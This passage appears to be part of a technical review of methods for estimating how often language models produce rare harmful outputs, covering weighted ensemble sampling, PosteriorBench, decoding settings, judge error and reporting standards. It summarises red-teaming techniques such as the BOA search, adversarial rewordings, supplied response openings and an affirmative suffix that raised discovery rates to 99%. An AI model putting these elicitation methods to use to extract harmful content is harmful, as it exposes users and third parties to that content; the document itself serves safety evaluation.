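Liu and colleagues compared all three approaches on a model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The rare event was a toxic continuation of one harmless opening. From 1,048,576 plain samples, they estimated its probability as 0.0000124. Each method then had 14,336 samples per run, and they report results over 40 runs. The estimates and standard deviations below are in units of 10⁻⁵, and the error is the distance of the average estimate from the reference:

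| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Error | Runs that gave zero | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 44.7% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 34.7% | 10.9% | 45.0% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 76.7% |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 97.3% |
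| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.1% |

The hit rate is the share of generated samples that are failures. The highest hit rate came with one of the worst estimates of how rare failures are, so producing many failures does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

The error column is less informative than it looks. The reference probability corresponds to only 13 failures, so its own 95% interval runs from about 0.0000066 to 0.000021. The average estimates of all the methods except random grouping lie inside that interval. (The shares of runs that gave zero also don't match whole numbers out of 40, so the exact counts behind them are unclear.)

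The standard deviations are more useful. At this probability, 14,336 plain samples would give a standard deviation of 2.94 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues calculate that their best version gives the same precision as 2.16 times that many plain samples. By the same calculation, twisted sequential Monte Carlo matches only 0.47 times that many, and Angell and colleagues' method 0.63 times. But plain sampling would return zero in about 84% of runs, so the specialised methods are much better at showing that the event can happen. The estimate from a single run of any of them could still be several times too high or too low.

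The same study tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs. Here the failures were much more common:

| Reference probability | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, error | Angell and colleagues' method, error | Weighted ensemble, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0259 | 54.4% | 30.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.0379 | 79.3% | 43.8% | 15.8% |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 128.8% | 25.6% |

Averaging five plain runs of the same size would typically give errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so the weighted ensemble is probably no better than plain sampling at these probabilities, except perhaps on the rarest failure.

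The comparison may also be unfair to Angell and colleagues' method. On the first two requests, only 2.34% and 1.88% of its samples were failures, which is lower than the unaltered model's rate. The altered copy is supposed to fail more often than the original, so these results suggest poor settings.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Using another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused samples from one search, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. The error of the two other methods rose from at most 7.5% to around 60%, because their searches had concentrated on the original, narrower event. The error of the best weighted ensemble versions stayed within about 2%. This is a good reason to prefer the method if an evaluator expects to revise the judge.

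### Extrapolating from mixed models

A proposal from May 2026 estimates the target model's failure rate without importance weights. The evaluator mixes the target with a less safe version, measures the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common, and extrapolates the trend to the unmixed target.

At each token, the mixture's probabilities are proportional to

P_target^a × P_unsafe^(1 − a)

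where a runs from 0 for the unsafe model to 1 for the target. The assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as a increases, once failures are no longer very common.

The assumption is nearly exact if one token decides between refusing and complying. Suppose the unsafe model complies 90% of the time and the target once in a million. The mixture complies 6.9% of the time at a = 0.3 and 1.5% at a = 0.4. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of these two rates gives an estimate of 1.4 in a million for the target. A few thousand samples would be enough to measure the two rates well, but small errors in them grow when the line is extended this far.

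The prediction can be far too low when there are two kinds of failure. Suppose the target and the unsafe model each also produce a second kind once in 10,000 responses. At a = 0.3 and 0.4, this second kind is so much rarer than the first that it barely changes the measured failure rate, and the line predicts 1.6 in a million. The true failure probability is about 101 in a million, more than 60 times as high. The line would bend as a approaches 1, but the evaluator could see the bend only by measuring mixtures whose failures are already rare.

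Longer responses involve many such choices, and the overall trend need not be straight. Extrapolation also lacks the protection against overestimates that unbiased weights provide. It seems most useful for choosing prompts for a more careful estimate.

### Probable examples or merely examples

A search that often finds failures may still find ones that the model itself would rarely produce. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested in *PosteriorBench* whether methods find the examples of a behaviour that a model would be likely to produce. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to generate 50 million responses to each of 20 ordinary user prompts. Each response was at most 50 tokens long, and they labelled all one billion.

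Simple text patterns define the seven behaviours, which include swearing, mentioning goblins and using a Chinese character in the answer. Xun and colleagues chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. A method passes if at least 10% of its samples show the behaviour. They then compare its examples with genuine ones from the billion responses, using two KL divergences, for which zero is the best score. Coverage is the average, over genuine examples, of the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the method's, so it is large if the method rarely produces what the model would. Realism averages the logarithm of the inverse ratio over the method's own examples, so it is large if the model is unlikely to produce them.

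For swearing in answer to a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged", three methods scored as follows:

| Method | Responses generated or scored to build it | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on genuine examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Choosing the best of many system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Altering activations | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The sample printed for altered activations is mostly gibberish with a swear word in it. It counts as an example of the behaviour, but the model ordinarily swears in fluent sentences.

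Across the 21 tasks, the methods that need no training were best at small budgets but stopped improving after about 100,000 responses. Choosing system prompts by their estimated realism worked better than choosing those with the highest hit rate, and mixing up to 16 prompts improved coverage further. Altering activations ranked below giving the model a single fixed instruction to show the behaviour. Altering activations passed on 12 tasks and failed every time on the other nine, including all those about goblins.

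Fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up after about a million responses and kept improving. None of the earlier training methods was more efficient, including contrastive twist learning, but Xun and colleagues tested its twisted model without the resampling steps. They also gave every method only yes-or-no labels, which are harder to learn from than a score that gives partial credit. Angell and colleagues' technique of mixing in the original model and then switching back to it improved both scores for every method combined with it.

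The number of samples needed to estimate p accurately depends largely on coverage. Xun and colleagues give the approximate number as e raised to the coverage score, divided by the hit rate. With a hit rate of 50%, a coverage score of 3.1 requires about 44 samples, and a score of 25.1 requires about 160 billion. With fewer samples, the estimate is likely to be too low.

The searches' own estimates, from 960 samples each, follow this pattern. Searches that needed fewer than 960 samples according to the formula had a median error of only about 7%, while most of the others underestimated p. The best methods without training were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at its largest budget reduced that factor to about four, or slightly over three with mixing and switching.

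Plain sampling would give a much better estimate at that largest budget. Four million plain responses would contain about 40 examples of even the rarest behaviour, enough to estimate p with a standard error of about 16%. Fine-tuning makes sense if the evaluator needs thousands more examples to study, but it is a poor way to get one estimate. The methods that need less compute are more useful when the budget is too small for plain sampling to find any examples and a very rough estimate is enough.

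These results are much less favourable to altered activations than those of Angell and colleagues, probably in large part because the behaviours differ. Removing a refusal lets the model give an answer it can already write fluently, whereas pushing it towards goblins requires changing what the answer is about.

Longer responses were harder still. Xun and colleagues tested answers of up to 2,048 tokens for two behaviours that require a judge model, one of which was falsely claiming to have a human body. The behaviours had probabilities of 0.00022 and 0.00086, well within the range of the main tasks, but every method scored worse than it did there. This was partly because small differences at each token add up over the response, and fine-tuning was not yet effective at the budget they allowed.

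## What does a failure on an unlikely branch say about the model in use?

A search that finds a harmful response shows that the model can produce it. Whether users will ever see such a response depends on the failure probability p, how often people send the prompt, and the decoding settings of the product they use.

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p each time, the expected number of failures is p times the number of uses. Suppose people send each of two prompts ten million times. If p is 4 in 10 million for the first prompt, the model fails on it about four times on average, and the chance that it never fails is about 2%. If p is 1 in 100 trillion for the second, the chance of even one failure is about one in ten million. A discovery rate counts the two prompts equally if a search finds a failure on each.

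Nazeri and colleagues found lower bounds of about these sizes for one request to Llama 3.2 3B and one to Phi-4. But a failure can be common even when its lower bound is tiny. Plain sampling of the Phi-4 request gave an upper limit of 26%, so ten million uses could produce anything from no failures to 2.6 million. An evaluator needs a good estimate of p, or a low upper bound on it, before calling a failure negligible.

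### How a rare failure can become common

Very rare failures are worth taking seriously partly because language models are used so often. Angell and colleagues note that people query them billions of times a day. But any single prompt makes up a tiny share of those queries. If a service handles two billion requests a day and one in a million is the same prompt, it takes almost 14 years for that prompt to be used ten million times. High volume is therefore a much stronger reason to take a failure seriously when many different prompts can cause it.

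People also word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the failure probability of every version. For one request, the estimates were:

| Model | Original wording | Rewording with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
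| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

If ten million people sent the original wording to Phi-4, about nine would get a harmful answer. If one in a thousand of them used the worst rewording instead, those 10,000 people would get about 1,900 harmful answers. The worst rewording's rate is the highest of 25 estimates, so it is likely to be somewhat too high, but estimation error is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

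An evaluator can use such estimates to predict how bad the worst of many new prompts will be. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of prompts exceed a given τ, for example, a group of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% quite accurately. They split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, and predicting the worst cases for new requests would be harder.

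Deliberate changes to a prompt have a larger effect. Lin and colleagues report that with adversarially reworded versions of its 128 test prompts, BOA found failures on 50 instead of 31 for Llama 3.1 8B, and on 60 instead of 27 for Qwen 3 8B. When Hajra and colleagues added a short affirmative phrase to the end of each AdvBench request, the discovery rate for 64 independent samples from Qwen3-32B rose from 15% to 99%.

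Further training could also make rare failures common. Hajra and colleagues warn that adversarial fine-tuning may do this, though they did not test it. Their retraining cut one model's discovery rate from 75% to 24%, so further training can change these probabilities, at least in the safe direction.

A standard result on reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how far training could push p in the other direction. In a common form of this training, the developer maximises the average reward minus β times the new model's KL divergence from the original model. The best solution gives each response y a probability proportional to

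P_original(y) × e^(reward(y)/β)

Suppose all failures earn the same reward and all other responses earn Δ less. Training then multiplies the odds of a failure by e^(Δ/β), which is about 22,000 if Δ/β is 10. A failure probability of one in a million becomes about 2%, while one in 100 trillion becomes about one in 4.5 billion. A model that starts with a far lower p would therefore still fail far less often after the same training.

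This calculation assumes that training reaches the best solution. In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen a failure only if the failure occurs during training, which is unlikely when p is extremely small. Rarity offers less protection if someone trains the model on harmful answers from another source. It may offer especially little in a model with shallow safety alignment, because training may only have to make harmful openings likely again.

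### Branches that a product never enters

The opposite worry is that a search may force the model into a branch that no deployed product would enter. An evaluator who supplies the opening of a response measures h, the failure rate within the branch, but not q, the chance of entering it. If each of five supplied tokens has a probability of 1%, the chance of entering the branch is one in ten billion. Even if every continuation fails, the expected number of failures from this branch in ten million uses is 0.001.

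Decoding settings can reduce the probability of a failure to exactly zero. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.9 removes every other first token, and so every response that begins differently. Top-k at 5 keeps the four most likely alternatives, however improbable they are. A failure that starts with one of those four tokens can therefore occur in a product that uses top-k at 5 but not in one that uses top-p at 0.9, even if both run the same model.

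Temperature doesn't remove branches unless it is zero, but low temperatures can make them almost unreachable. At 0.2, a token that is 100 times less likely than the top one becomes ten billion times less likely. The table shows how the lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues changed with temperature for one request to Llama 3.2 3B, with top-k at 10:

| Temperature | Lower bound on p | Expected failures in ten million uses, at least |
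|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.000000000004 |
| 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 |

As far as these bounds show, the same harmful content is practically absent at a temperature of 0.2, but it is guaranteed to appear occasionally at 0.8. Each search finds only some of the harmful responses, so the small drop in the bound from 0.8 to 1.0 doesn't mean that the model is safer at 1.0.

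How much a forced branch matters therefore depends on who controls the decoding settings. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose these settings and supply the opening, so the failure rate within a branch matters directly for such a model. If a company fixes the settings of its chat product, users can't reach the branches those settings exclude unless the company changes the settings.

### BOA's results under different decoding settings

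Lin and colleagues tested how much sampling settings matter by running BOA, their search above a probability floor, on Llama 3.1 8B with top-p values of 0.8 and 0.9, top-k values of 5, 10 and 20, and temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. Under the model's default settings (top-p 0.9 and temperature 0.6), BOA found failures on 24% of prompts. With top-k sampling, it found failures on over 90% of prompts for all three values of k.

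Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two settings prune the tree of possible outputs. When the model strongly favours a refusal, top-p may leave almost no other tokens to try, while top-k always leaves k tokens. They suggest testing with both, using top-p to see how strongly safety training concentrates probability on refusals and top-k to see what else the model could write.

The 90% figure describes what is reachable and is not a failure rate for a product that uses top-k. Suppose top-k at 5 keeps a token with a probability of 0.001. About one in a thousand user responses will contain that token at that position. BOA's trials choose evenly among the permitted tokens near the start of a response, so they would select it about one time in five. BOA's floor also depends on the decoding settings, because it is set relative to ordinary responses under the same settings. The two discovery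 rates may therefore reflect different floors as well as different trees.

For 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA found no failure under the default settings but found one under every alternative. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has overfitted to the default settings. They may be right, but the default settings exclude many branches regardless of training, and this alone could produce the pattern. A better test would be to retrain a model with different decoding settings and check whether the set of safe prompts changes.

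It is also doubtful that all 30 prompts are safe under the default settings. BOA completed its search without finding a failure on only eight of the 128 prompts, so it must have run out of time on at least 22 of the 30 and may have missed failures there. At the same temperature, top-p at 0.9 keeps every token that top-p at 0.8 keeps, so a harmful response found at 0.8 also exists at 0.9, although it may fall below the floor there.

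### False alarms in a large search

So far, the calculations have taken the judge's labels as correct. In a large search, even a very accurate judge can produce failures that aren't there. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless responses. If a model gives 1,024 harmless responses to a prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

A perfectly safe model tested this way would have a discovery rate of about 64%. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% per prompt, the judge could wrongly flag at most one in about 20,000 harmless responses. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If it wrongly flags one common wording of a refusal, false alarms will be very frequent on some prompts and absent on others.

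When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. With 100 prompts and 1,024 responses to each, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-failures raises about 102 false alarms. If each response has a 0.0001 probability of being a failure and the judge detects 90% of failures, it also flags about nine real ones, so only about one flagged response in 12 is a failure.

Confirming in advance that a judge is accurate enough is harder than removing its false alarms afterwards. By the rule of three, showing that its error rate on harmless responses is below one in 20,000 would require testing it on about 60,000 responses that people have confirmed are harmless, and it would have to make no errors. Reading the 111 or so flagged responses would take a day or two at most.

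Judge errors are a bigger problem when the judge also guides the search. Suppose a judge always mistakes one kind of harmless answer for a failure, and independent sampling produces that kind about once in every 1,000 responses. A guided search gives high scores to the prefixes that lead to these answers and draws more samples from them, so these answers could make up most of what it finds. The evaluator would then see many similar "failures", which look more convincing than a single one but all come from the same error.

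The choice of judge can also change the discovery rate. While developing BOA, Lin and colleagues tried several judges on Llama 2. The discovery rate was 35% with a word filter, 53% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 70% with a smaller Qwen2.5 model. They kept the judge with the highest rate. Without human labels, a higher rate could mean that a judge finds more real failures or that it raises more false alarms. All the reported percentages fit a test of only 19 or 20 prompts, so a difference of five points may come from a single prompt.

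### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels, provides the most direct evidence on judge error. The researchers ran several attack methods and repeated direct requests on four open models. They selected responses that looked harmful using the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used for harmful requests. Human labellers found many of the selected responses harmless.

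Four other judges did little better than chance at separating the real failures from the false alarms. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing gives 50%, the accuracy of a judge from HarmBench ranged from 45% on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on direct requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cut-off didn't help much. In the audit, a judge called JailJudge scored harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B above harmless ones between 48% and 64% of the time, and it did worst on an attack that used a judge's scores to guide its search.

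These results show that a second automated judge may be a poor check on what a search has found. They do not mean that judges label ordinary refusals at random, because the test included only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which leaves out the obvious refusals that make up most of a plain sample. For the same reason, the test doesn't give the false-alarm rate for the formula above or show how many failures StrongREJECT missed.

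Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because judges tend to share their mistakes. In the audit, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the other judges mislabelled a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17%. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to only 70%, which is probably too high because the researchers chose those requests using the same labels.

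Such errors can reverse a comparison between methods. In one of the audit's examples, the attack with the highest reported success rate sampled responses to up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request. This attack had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by its judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

That correction is too severe when a search has flagged several responses to the same request. If the precision is 30% and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of m flagged responses is a real failure is 1 − 0.7^m. This is 30% for one response, 83% for five and 97% for ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Ten near-copies of one response should count as one, because the judge will probably make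 the same mistake on all of them.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applies a correction of this kind, with more favourable results for repeated sampling. Success rates for repeated sampling fell considerably in some settings but stayed well above those for a single answer. The correction often reduced them less than it reduced single-answer rates, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. Judge error can therefore greatly inflate a discovery rate, but it doesn't account for the general finding that more samples reveal more failures.

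### Scoring incoherent responses

Improbable responses are more often incoherent, which makes them harder to label. Nazeri and colleagues print one Phi-4 response that begins with a stray string of letters, followed by a word on their list, and they count it as a failure like any other because it contains that word. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives distorted text as one reason judges do badly on the results of attacks, but it compares accuracy by attack, model and topic rather than by how distorted the text is, so the size of this effect is unclear.

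In their tests for sycophancy and hallucination, Angell and colleagues counted a response as a failure only if a judge model gave it separate scores of at least 50 out of 100 for coherence and for the unwanted trait. Excluding incoherent responses this way is sensible in a search among unlikely branches, as long as the evaluator also reports how many were excluded.

A coherent response may still be useless to someone who wants to cause harm. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model complied, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. That definition suits a test of whether safety training holds, but estimating the damage a model could do requires a stricter one, usually with experts checking the content.

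### What a report has to state

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about system safety or attack strength rest on success rates that aren't comparable or don't measure what they are supposed to. To avoid drawing such conclusions from a search over responses, readers need at least five pieces of information.

- **The budget in tokens.** BOA's limit of ten minutes per prompt allows more searching on faster hardware, while a count of finished responses hides the cost of those that a search abandoned. The report should also say how much computing went into judging, training and choosing settings.
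- **The decoding settings.** These should include the settings of the search and those of the product. If they differ, the report should say whether the product could generate the failures at all.
- **The judge's errors.** People should check the flagged responses and a random sample of the others, and the report should give both error rates. Agreement with human labels on some earlier benchmark isn't enough.
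- **The probability of what the search found.** The most useful figure is an estimate of p with its uncertainty. If that is too expensive, the branch probability and the failure rate within the branch are much more informative than the probability of one exact text.
- **Whether the search was exhaustive.** The report should separate prompts on which the search covered everything above its limit from prompts on which it ran out of time, and say how much of the model's probability remained unexplored.

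Suppose a search on one prompt, run at the product's own settings, finds a branch with a probability of 0.00002. The evaluator then draws 50 new continuations from that branch, and human readers confirm three failures among them. If people send the prompt ten million times a year, the model will enter the branch about 200 times and fail in about 12 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on the branch is 1.3% to 16.5%, which corresponds to roughly 3 to 33 failures a year.

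Without the branch probability, the same three failures could mean anything from practically no harmful answers a year to about 600,000, if nearly every response entered the branch. If the search left 5% of the model's probability unexplored, other branches could add as many as 500,000 failures to the 12 expected.
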